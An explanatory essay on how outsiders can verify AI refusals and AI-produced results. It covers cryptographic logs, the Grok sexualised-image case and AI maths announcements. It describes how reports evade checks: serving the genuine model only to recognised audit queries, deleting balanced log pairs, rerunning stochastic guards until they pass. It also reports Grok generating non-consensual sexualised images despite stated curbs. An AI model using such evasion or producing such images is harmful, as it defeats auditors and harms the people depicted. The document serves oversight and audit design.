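# Verifying what an AI system said or refused when only one party can query it

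## What an outsider can and cannot check

Verifying what an AI system said means establishing, for someone who was not present, what question it received and how it replied. With a public chatbot, anyone can at least type in the same question. That check is missing when only one party, the *holder*, can query the system or has the only record of its answers. An *outsider* is anyone who has to rely on the holder's report, such as a regulator, court, journalist or customer. This is an old problem in AI policy. An early report on verifiable claims by OpenAI and its co-authors listed ten mechanisms that might help outsiders check what developers say about their systems, including third-party auditing, audit trails and secure hardware.

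Suppose a developer has a language model that nobody else can query, and it announces, "We asked question q on 3 March, and the model refused." The statement may well be true, but there are at least six ways it could be false, or true but misleading.

### How the report could mislead

The developer may have altered what the model said. This can happen without forgery, because many replies fall between refusing and answering, and someone has to decide how to label them. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), a study of how consistently models refuse harmful requests, adds a third label, "partial", for replies that give limited information with caveats. A summary that labels such a reply "refused" misreports what the model said.

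The model that answered may not be the one the company advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes substitutes a company can serve: a smaller model of the same family, a model from a different family, a version with extra training, or a quantised copy, which stores the model's weights (its learned numbers) at lower precision to save memory. Companies usually do this to save money, though they may also reroute requests innocently when one variant is overloaded. Asking the model what it is helps little. In the paper's tests, models could often name their family and maker, but they answered questions about size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time.

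Hidden instructions may have shaped the reply. Most services put a *system prompt*, text the user does not see, before the user's question. Cai and colleagues used one to tell three models from other makers that they were Meta's LLaMA, and questioning the models then became a much less accurate way to identify them. A system prompt telling the model to decline anything on q's subject could produce a refusal just as easily, and the announcement would not show it.

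The developer may have asked many times and picked one result to report. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different replies. Larsen ran one request for a copyrighted passage 20 times and got 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones. Anyone who asked that question often enough could have reported any of the three results. If a model refuses with probability p, then n independent attempts yield at least one refusal with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that refuses only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of refusing at least once in 20 attempts.

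Many services run a separate classifier that screens questions and answers, and to an outsider its block can look like a refusal by the model. The difference matters if the claim is about the model, since somebody may later run the same model without the classifier. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats seeing the classifier's responses as a deeper level of access than plain querying, so an evaluator who can only ask questions may be unable to tell a block from a refusal.

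Or the developer may never have put the question at all. The announcement would read exactly the same.

### Four questions

These faults lead to four questions that an outsider can put to any report of this kind.

1. Did the system produce these words? This is *authenticity*: the reported words came from the system and nobody altered them. A doctored transcript fails here, and so does a reply to a question that nobody asked.
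2. Which model and settings produced them? *Model identity* covers the weights, the hidden instructions and the settings. The swapped model, the undisclosed system prompt and the filter's block all belong here.
3. Is the record complete? *Completeness* means that the record leaves out no question and no answer within its stated scope. Nineteen unreported attempts break it if the scope is "every time we asked q on 3 March". They do not break it if the scope is "one example", which is why the scope needs stating.
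4. Can an outsider check the content without the system? If the developer had announced a mathematical proof, a mathematician could go through the steps, and the proof would stand or fall whoever wrote it.

A refusal has no such content. In the example above, the answer to the fourth question is no, so the outsider has to rely on the other three.

### Who the holder is, and what others may see

The developer is the obvious holder of query access, but an evaluator under contract can be one too. The public then relies on the evaluator's report about a model it cannot query itself. The evaluator is also an outsider to the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that third-party access remains at the developer's discretion and often amounts to sending questions through an interface and reading the responses.

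When a customer runs a private copy of a model, even the company that made it can be unable to see what it says. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in a court filing that it has no visibility into its technology once the Pentagon has deployed it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon and had reason to stress its lack of control. But if its description is right, only the Pentagon could report what Claude answered or refused there.

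Intermediary platforms pass a user's question on to models that other companies run. *API-TAIL* (2026) used one such platform, OpenRouter, to test a method for detecting swapped models. The test covered 26 honest services offering two openly available models. Both the platform and the company running the model can keep a record or change a setting, and the user may hear from only one of them.

An outsider's ability to check any of these holders depends on two kinds of access. *Query access* is the ability to put one's own questions to the system and see the answers, which shows how it behaves now. *Log access* is the ability to read records of past questions and answers without being able to ask new ones, which shows how the system behaved in the past if the records are accurate. An outsider can have either kind without the other. *Frontier AI Auditing* treats access to logs separately from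 its levels of access to the model, so an evaluator could inspect a model's weights and never see a log.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an invented incident to show how access affects what investigators can conclude about the same event. A financial firm deploys another company's AI assistant, which begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the prompts and the record of the assistant's actions, but no access to the weights. The model's provider has the weights and the training data. The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. The provider reaches a high-confidence finding, the firm a medium-confidence one and the regulator a low-confidence one. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes the more general point that no single actor has complete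 visibility into a complex AI system.

Log access also requires that someone kept a log. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence by how fast it decays. The full text that the model received, including the system prompt and any documents fetched for it, is among the quickest to go, and usually disappears with the request unless someone stored it. The weights last much longer, but the provider keeps them. So an outsider who suspects hidden instructions needs text that its holder can lose simply by not saving it.

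The holder may also offer to run the outsider's question and send back the result. This resembles query access, but the outsider receives only another report from the holder. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* warns that this arrangement restricts the auditor's ability to produce and verify results.

### Why asking again does not settle it

If the developer relents and lets an outsider put question q to the model in June, an answer would not prove the March report false, nor would a refusal prove it true.

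One reason is random sampling, in which a setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. Larsen put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each across four temperatures. Depending on the model, the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the prompts. In the five runs at the highest temperature, it changed for roughly 13% to 24%. Verdicts varied most for requests touching on copyright and hardly at all for those about self-harm. These models have 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the largest systems. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) takes prompts that newer open models refuse with the randomness off, and counts how many get at least one coherent non-refusal in ten tries. Under ordinary sampling, the share that do grows with temperature.

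A single reply is still some evidence of how a model usually behaves. For one of Larsen's models, a single run matched the verdict from many runs 92.5% of the time. But the claim about 3 March concerns one past event, and a rate measured in June cannot show what happened that day.

Turning off the randomness does not fully help either. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes sending one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to a large open model at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely word. The model gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

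The same prompt can get different replies because computers round numbers, which makes the order of additions matter. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. A tiny difference can then change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, after which the replies diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips also change replies. Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical replies by fixing the order of the operations, with some loss of speed, but only whoever runs the server can choose to do this.

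A provider may also update or retire a model without notice. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical incident, the regulator learns only later that this has happened. They say the field lacks a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact version and configuration that produced it, and they call for one. The input also differs if q is asked after a long conversation or under another system prompt, even if the user's words are the same.

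Finally, the holder may know it is being tested. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely audit questions and sends them to the genuine model, while other traffic goes to a cheaper one. Statistical tests over many replies can catch some substitutions, but as *API-TAIL* points out, if a provider swaps models for only a fraction of requests, the swap is not visible in any single response. Even a successful test describes the service only during the test, so it does not verify the reply of 3 March.

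### Fixing a record in advance

Since the past cannot be rerun, much depends on what the holder fixed at the time. A few tools from cryptography do this work.

A *cryptographic hash* turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly recover the text from its hash or find two texts with the same hash. Under the common SHA-256 standard, "hello" gives a hash beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. An outsider who wrote down the hash of a transcript in March can tell in June whether even one letter has changed.

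A *commitment* uses a hash to fix data in advance without revealing it. Suppose the developer wants to commit to the result "refused" on Monday and reveal it on Friday. Publishing the hash of "refused" alone would reveal the result early, because anyone could hash the few possible results and compare. So the developer adds a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes that hash. On Friday it reveals both the result and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check them. The developer can no longer switch that commitment to "answered". But it could have published a separate commitment to each possible result and revealed only the convenient one, so outsiders also need to know how many commitments it made.

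A *Merkle tree* extends the idea to a whole list of entries. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, give the construction. Take four logged results:

```
              root
            /      \
          AB        CD
         /  \      /  \
        A    B    C    D
        |    |    |    |
        1    2    3    4

1: q1 answered    2: q2 refused
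3: q3 answered    4: q4 blocked
```

A, B, C and D are the hashes of entries 1 to 4. AB is the hash of A and B together, CD is the hash of C and D together, and the root is the hash of AB and CD. (The specification puts different markers in front of entries and pairs before hashing, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.) The developer publishes only the root. To show later that entry 2 was in the list, the developer hands over the entry and two hashes, A and CD. The outsider hashes the entry to get B, combines A with B to get AB, combines AB with CD, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, entry 2 was in the list, and the outsider has confirmed this without reading the other three entries. This is an *inclusion proof*, and for a list of a million entries it needs only about 20 hashes.

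The developer cannot now change, remove or add an entry without changing the root. But if it asked a fifth question and never entered it, the tree contains no evidence of that question. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the record, but it cannot show whether the holder left others out. *Transparency logs* are append-only public records that expose an operator who deletes or rewrites entries. They are built on such trees and have the same limit.

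A *digital signature* establishes who vouches for a record, which none of these tools does. The developer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. It signs the line "3 March, q, refused" with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. If someone changes "refused" to "answered", the check fails. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards agency, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown it later.

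A signature on a transcript proves who vouched for it, but not that a model wrote any of it. An employee could type q and a polite refusal into a text file and sign it with the company's key, and the signature would be valid. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that a provider acting in bad faith can also make up the outputs behind published test results. Part of their remedy is to publish a hash of the model's weights, which works as a commitment to the model and exposes a later swap. They then tie the hash to a particular reply with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a computation was done as claimed and reveals nothing else about its secret inputs. Another option is *attestation*, in which the hardware signs a statement about which software it is running.

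## Grok's image refusals and the proposed refusal log

In January 2026, users of the social media platform X could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter a photograph and see the result. Outsiders could therefore query Grok, but only xAI, which also owns X, had access to the logs showing how often it had refused other people's requests. When the company said it had tightened its safeguards, reporters and regulators could test that claim only with their own requests.

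### What outsiders could count

Grok has a public account on X that answers users' posts. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users flocked to the account, and many asked it to undress women and children in photographs. Grok posted the results in public, so outsiders could collect them. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from a company that gathers posts on X. They found more than 4.4 million Grok images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

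To estimate how many were sexualised, the Times ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images. One model picked out images containing women, the other judged whether an image was sexual, and people then checked a selection by hand. The Times estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, or 41% of the total. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and scaled this up to an estimate of about 3 million, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center's figure is higher partly because it also counted men and children.

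The Center's estimate for sexualised images of children is less certain, because it extrapolates from 101 images in the sample to more than 23,000. With a count that small, chance alone could move the estimate by about a fifth in either direction. A third count comes from *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the research group AI Forensics, which examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them.

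These figures count images that Grok posted, so they don't give a refusal rate, and a refusal often leaves nothing to count. Aaj News' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* recounts that Reuters looked at public requests in early January and found at least 21 cases in which Grok fully complied. In one exchange, a user got the bikini picture he wanted and asked for a more transparent version, and Grok did not appear to respond. It may have refused, failed, or never processed the request, and the public posts don't show which. Grok's app and website also made images in private, where nobody outside the company could count images or refusals.

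### What X promised and what testers found

X first limited image generation on the platform to paying users. In mid-January it announced that it would stop people from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. It also said that it and xAI would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal, according to a timeline by Futurism. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's public account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The new limits did not apply to the app or the website.

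Nine reporters tested Grok's new image curbs for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). They uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27 and 28 January. In 31 of those first 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every identical or near-identical prompt.

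The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence that the safeguards improved. With samples this small, a difference that large would turn up about one time in ten even if nothing had changed, and X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked what they had changed between the two rounds.

Across both rounds of Reuters' testing, 24 prompts did not produce the sexualised image. Grok replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of these cases. In others it did not respond, gave a generic error message or returned pictures of different people who looked AI-generated. Reuters could not always establish why a prompt had failed. Even the testers who typed the prompts therefore could not say how many of the 24 were refusals, and it would have been hard to contradict a company that reported all of them as refusals.

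Regulators found the same conflict between what the company reported and what Grok did. In January, three Brazilian authorities sent X a joint recommendation that built on a technical assessment by the country's data protection agency, according to CADE's *Brazilian authorities issue joint recommendation to X over Grok AI*. X answered that it had deleted thousands of posts and suspended hundreds of accounts. According to Firstpost, the authorities said in February that checks had found users could still make sexualised deepfakes, and they criticised X's reply for lacking transparency.

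On 12 March, a Dutch court heard a case brought by Offlimits, a nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, according to the translated judgment published by Offlimits (2026). xAI argued that it had tightened its safeguards in January and could not stop all abuse of its tools. The companies had also written to Offlimits, categorically rejecting any suggestion that Grok could generate such content. Yet on the day of that letter, Grok made a video of the disputed kind from a single uploaded photograph, without verifying consent. The court held that this "raises reasonable doubt" about the companies' certainty, as Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* recounts. It also noted that xAI was arguing both that generating child sexual abuse material was now impossible and that nobody could technically give a 100% guarantee.

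The court ruled against the companies on 26 March. It set a penalty of 100,000 euros per day of non-compliance and barred xAI from offering Grok on X while in breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026).

One video was enough in the Dutch case because the companies had claimed that such content could not be generated. A single image cannot refute a claim such as "Grok refuses 95% of these requests", and outsiders' tests cannot confirm it for the requests that other people sent. Confirming it requires a record of those requests and their outcomes, and a reason to believe the record.

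### How a transparency log works

A transparency log is one way to give outsiders such a reason. The company fixes its record as events happen, with a second party, instead of describing them afterwards. Suppose it wants to log that Grok refused a request:

1. The company writes the entry and signs it.
2. It sends the signed entry to the log's operator, ideally a separate organisation. The operator checks the signature and adds the entry to a Merkle tree, the structure of paired hashes described earlier.
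3. The operator returns a *receipt*, a signed proof that the entry is in the tree. Anyone who has the operator's public key can check the receipt without contacting the operator.
4. The operator periodically signs and publishes the tree's current root, which commits it to everything logged so far.

The receipt shows that an entry was in the log at one moment. An outsider also wants to know that the operator has not removed or rewritten anything since. Suppose she kept the root of the four-entry tree from the previous section, and the log has now grown to eight entries:

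```
                  new root
                /          \
        old root            EFGH
        /      \           /     \
      AB        CD       EF       GH
     /  \      /  \     /  \     /  \
    A    B    C    D   E    F   G    H
```

The operator sends her a *consistency proof*, which here is a single hash, EFGH. She combines it with the old root she kept and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had changed entry 2 from "refused" to "answered", the two would not match. When the old log's size is not a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes, but it stays short even for very large logs.

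A dishonest operator can also keep two logs. It shows the regulator a log in which entry 2 reads "refused" and shows a journalist one in which entry 2 reads "answered". Both logs only grow and give valid receipts, so neither observer notices anything wrong. This is called a *split view*, or *equivocation*.

Observers can detect conflicting logs by comparing the signed roots they have received. If the regulator and the journalist hold different roots for a log of the same size, the operator has signed two conflicting histories, and they can show anyone both signatures as proof. If the log sizes differ, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof between the two roots, which it cannot produce if the logs have diverged. These checks work only if observers are in touch with each other, so an operator with only one observer can show it whatever it likes.

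### What the SCITT standard covers

In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published a general design for such logs as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026) wrote the design, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), with software supply chains in mind. For example, a software maker might sign and register a list of the components in its program, and a customer could later check that the maker had registered it.

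The standard defines the format of a signed entry, a minimal wrapper for receipts, and the checks an operator must make before adding an entry. The operator must verify the signature and register its own admission rules in the log, where auditors can see them. The log must be append-only, show everyone the same sequence of entries, and keep enough information for auditors to repeat the operator's checks. Whoever uses the standard decides what the entries are about.

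Receipts must support inclusion proofs, which show that an entry is in the log. Consistency proofs, which show that entries were only added and never changed or removed, are optional. Without them, an outsider who holds many receipts may be unable to show that the log is append-only unless she can read all of it and rebuild it. Several independent operators can also register the same entry, so an issuer doesn't have to depend on a single operator.

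Birkholz and colleagues say that registration proves the issuer made a statement, but the statement may be false. The design makes registered statements hard to take back, which is useful when a company changes its story, but issuers can still register some statements and withhold others.

### A log for refusals

Tokachi Kamimura of the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan has proposed using SCITT to record refusals. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) gives the Grok incident as its motivation. Kamimura had posted version 02 by the end of January 2026, and the latest version, 04, dates from 24 October 2026. The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, a working document. The IETF has approved the SCITT architecture but has neither endorsed nor adopted this draft.

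The scheme works as follows. When a request arrives, the AI system writes an ATTEMPT entry before any safety check begins. The entry contains the time, an identifier for the system, the type of input and a hash of the prompt. Once the system has dealt with the request, it writes exactly one outcome entry that points back to the attempt:

- DENY if it refused the request
- GENERATE if it produced the content
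- ERROR if something broke

An auditor can then check that attempts = denials + generations + errors, and that each outcome belongs to a different attempt. The log's operator does not check this.

The order matters because a system that wrote its first entry only after the safety check could leave out the requests that went badly. If the ATTEMPT is already registered, the company cannot drop an embarrassing outcome without leaving an attempt that has no outcome, and an auditor will see it. (The request might also still be in progress, so Kamimura recommends that companies state how long outcomes can take.)

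The draft forbids storing the prompt itself, since the log would otherwise become a collection of abusive requests. A user who still has her prompt can hash it and look for the matching entry. But Kamimura warns that somebody with a list of likely prompts could do the same to find out what others asked. To guard against this, the draft relies on measures such as limits on who may search the log. Unlike the commitments described earlier, it does not add a secret random number to the prompt before hashing.

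Hashing also prevents an auditor from seeing what the system refused. If the log shows 940 denials, they might be requests to undress a colleague or harmless requests that an overcautious filter blocked. A company could raise its refusal rate by sending its own system a thousand prompts the system was sure to refuse and logging them all correctly, and the log would still balance.

The company also chooses the labels. Several of the outcomes Reuters got would be hard to classify. A generic error message might mean a refusal, which should be logged as DENY, or a breakdown, which should be logged as ERROR. A picture of some other person would count as GENERATE, although the reporter did not get what he asked for. The fields for the model's name and the generated image's hash are both optional. A DENY entry with a valid receipt therefore establishes only that the company claimed a refusal at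 a certain time, not which model refused or whether any model did.

### Deleting requests in pairs

Because the auditor's check compares totals, it misses deletions that keep the totals in balance. Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests for sexualised pictures of real people. It denies 940, generates 50 and fails on 10. Before showing the log to an auditor, the company removes 20 of the requests that produced pictures, deleting each ATTEMPT together with its GENERATE:

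| | Full log | 20 pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ATTEMPT | 1,000 | 980 |
| DENY | 940 | 940 |
| GENERATE | 50 | 30 |
| ERROR | 10 | 10 |
| Refusal rate | 94.0% | 95.9% |

The second column also balances, since 980 = 940 + 30 + 10. If the company had deleted only the 20 GENERATE entries, the auditor would have found 20 attempts without an outcome. If it had deleted all 50 pairs, the log would still have balanced at 950 = 940 + 0 + 10, and the service would have appeared never to have produced a forbidden picture.

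A commitment to the whole log lets a regulator detect deleted attempt-outcome pairs, provided that the company made the commitment before the deletion. The full log has 2,000 entries, one attempt and one outcome for each request. A regulator who kept the signed root for those entries can ask to see them, and the company cannot produce a shortened list that matches the root. Kamimura explains in version 04 that the balance check alone does not reveal deleted pairs and that detecting them requires such a commitment. Version 03, from August, has the same balance rule but not this explanation.

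The log's protection therefore depends on when the company registers its entries. The draft requires the system to create the ATTEMPT before the safety check, but it does not require the company to register it by then. Kamimura suggests registering periodically, for instance once a day, for the simplest deployments and within seconds for the strictest. A company that registers at midnight could delete the 20 pairs at 11 p.m., when no outsider would yet hold a root or a receipt that covered them. The log would still be flawless from its first published root onwards.

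The draft provides no way to detect a pair deleted before registration or a request that the system never logged. Kamimura acknowledges the second gap in every recent version but has become more careful in describing it. Version 03 stated that writing the ATTEMPT first "prevents" selective logging. In version 04, Kamimura drops that word and claims only that selective logging becomes detectable among the attempts that the company registered. Version 03 also presented trusted hardware as the way to prevent selective logging completely. Version 04 adds that such hardware, which can at best attest to the software it runs, does not by itself establish that every request was logged.

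Outsiders who can query the system could partly check the log themselves. If xAI had kept such a log and let the Reuters reporters search it, the reporters could have hashed their 98 prompts and looked for each one. A missing entry would have shown that a request was not logged, and a DENY for a prompt that had produced a picture would have shown that the label was false. If a company leaves out 2% of requests at random, 98 test prompts have about an 86% chance (1 − 0.98⁹⁸) of including at least one unlogged request. This works only for testers who look like ordinary users, because a company that can recognise testers would log their requests properly. It also requires the company to hash exactly what the testers typed, and the draft gives users no right to search the log or to receive the receipts for their own requests.

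Kamimura knows of no implementation of the proposed refusal log by anyone outside his organisation. The organisation has published a proof of concept for a related specification, but has not assessed it against the entries defined in the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted a file of these records in a proceeding.

### Signed records of staged attacks

*Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026; version 02, July), a second individual draft also without IETF endorsement, avoids the problem of unlogged users by leaving users out. It describes a *refusal digest*, a signed file recording attacks that an operator has staged against its own system. These systems govern AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and decide which changes an agent may make. One such attack is an attempt to pass an amendment that the rules forbid.

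For each attack, the operator sets up a fresh, isolated copy of the system and tries to break a rule. The digest records the attack in plain language, the exact refusal message and every event the copy logged during the attempt. It also names the events that would have appeared if the attack had succeeded, such as "AmendmentRatified". A verifier checks the signatures and hashes, confirms that none of the forbidden events is among the logged events and recounts the totals. A digest that records a successful attack is still valid, so a verifier has to check separately whether the system refused every attack.

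An operator might run the attacks once, get a good result and publish it again every month. To prevent this, each digest includes a *seed*, a 32-byte number that determines the names and some of the ordering in that run. A verifier recalculates these from the seed. If the operator has reused last month's events under this month's seed, the names will not match. Sabey recommends computing each seed from the previous digest, which also links the digests in a chain.

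The operator can choose the first seed freely. Sabey argues that this gives it no advantage, because the system must refuse the attacks under any seed. That is right if the guard is a fixed rule that gives the same verdict every time, but not if it is a language model whose verdicts vary. If such a guard refused each of ten attacks 90% of the time, independently, it would refuse all ten in about 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰), and the operator would need about three runs on average to get one it could publish. Chaining would not reveal the discarded runs, since the operator could repeat the attacks under the same seed.

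Sabey states that the digest is self-attested. The operator runs the attacks and signs the result, and no independent party confirms that it ran them honestly. The digest also doesn't show which build of the system the operator attacked, so the build that refused everything might not be the one customers use. Sabey lists countersignatures by independent testers and a hash of the deployed software as later additions.

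Kamimura describes the two drafts as complementary, though he defines no mapping between their records. His log would cover real requests without showing their content. The digest covers only the operator's own trial requests, which it shows exactly. If the digest had been adapted to image requests, xAI could have published a valid one in mid-January showing that Grok refused every bikini request xAI tried, during the same three days in which Grok gave Reuters 45 sexualised pictures.

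## Results announced from models that outsiders cannot query

Unlike a refusal, a mathematical proof has content that outsiders can check without the model. But a company that announces a theorem from an unreleased model claims both that the theorem is true and that the model produced the proof in a certain way, for instance from one prompt and without a mathematician's help. Checking the proof tests only the first claim.

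In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and scored 35 of 42 points. Former medallists graded the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, and OpenAI posted the solutions so that anyone could grade them again. Outsiders had only OpenAI's word that the model had kept to the contest's time limits and used no tools or outside help. The Decoder reported that critics complained OpenAI had said little about the model's design, training data and cost. Companies have since moved on to open research problems, which have no known solutions to grade against.

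### What a proof checker establishes

Specialists can take months to read a long proof, so companies often publish a second version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anyone can run this check on their own computer, and the result does not depend on who or what wrote the code.

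If the check succeeds, the theorem as stated in the code follows from the axioms that the code uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post on an earlier OpenAI release, describes what can still be wrong. The code may include an added axiom that assumes the hard part, or it may bypass the kernel. The theorem stated in the code may also differ from the one announced.

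Suppose someone claims to have proved that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. The theorem in their Lean code is that for every number N there are primes p and q, both larger than N, that differ by at most 2. They forgot to require that p and q be different. Any prime larger than N, paired with itself, satisfies this statement, so Lean accepts a short and easy proof that leaves the twin prime conjecture unproved.

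A tool called *comparator* guards against some of this by checking that the finished proof establishes exactly the statement in a separate file and uses only permitted axioms. A mathematician still has to read that file and its definitions, but they are usually far shorter than the proof.

The written proof can also differ from the code that Lean checked. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem that asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared them and found that they do not match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but one that differs from the written proof. OpenAI says its models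 may have found two proofs.

Lean also can't show where a proof came from, so it can't settle the dispute over this one. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied the rumours about the proof's origins, Scientific American reported.

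Lean also does not check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

### Anthropic's zeta result

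The zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where it equals zero, carry detailed information about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised this bound to 67.2%, meaning that for large T, at least about 67.2% of these zeros up to height T are on the line.

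Anthropic published Claude's paper, a shorter note for experts, a Lean version that passes comparator, Claude's account of how it reached the result, and detailed transcripts. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, validated the paper. Two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it at short notice, though Anthropic doesn't report what they concluded. Goldston co-wrote some of the work the proof builds on, so he was well placed to spot a mistake. Together with the Lean version, these reviews are strong evidence that the theorem is true.

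Anthropic is the only source for how Claude found the proof. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked the model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis itself. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 other instances of itself, each doing part of the work. This second session produced the new bound as a by-product. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, and Anthropic says that Sumner's messages were mostly encouragement such as "keep going".

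An outsider can search the transcripts for a mathematical hint from Sumner, but she cannot rerun the model or confirm that the transcripts are complete. She also cannot learn from Anthropic's post how many other famous problems its staff had tried on Claude without success.

The bound may already be obsolete. According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a second-hand Russian account, Alpöge announced in November a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, and researchers then verified it. If the proof holds, all of these zeros lie on the line, but it would add no evidence about how Claude worked in August.

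### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a problem in theoretical computer science.

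OpenAI disclosed the number of problems and estimates of the computing power, but not the prompts or the model's name. It says that most results followed one fixed procedure and took, on average, the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its paid service. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists exceptions, including a result on the zeta function, where people edited the write-up for readability. The release has summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* reports a spokesperson's statement that nearly all the results came from one instruction to one AI agent, though some needed several attempts.

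It is also unclear who chose the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of them itself, because they doubt anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that were so specialised or went against what experts believed. It also reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the figure of 4,000 is harder to interpret, because a model that picks its own questions may favour ones it can answer.

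OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The company also revised 14 others. OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae credits experts with detecting the error behind the withdrawals.

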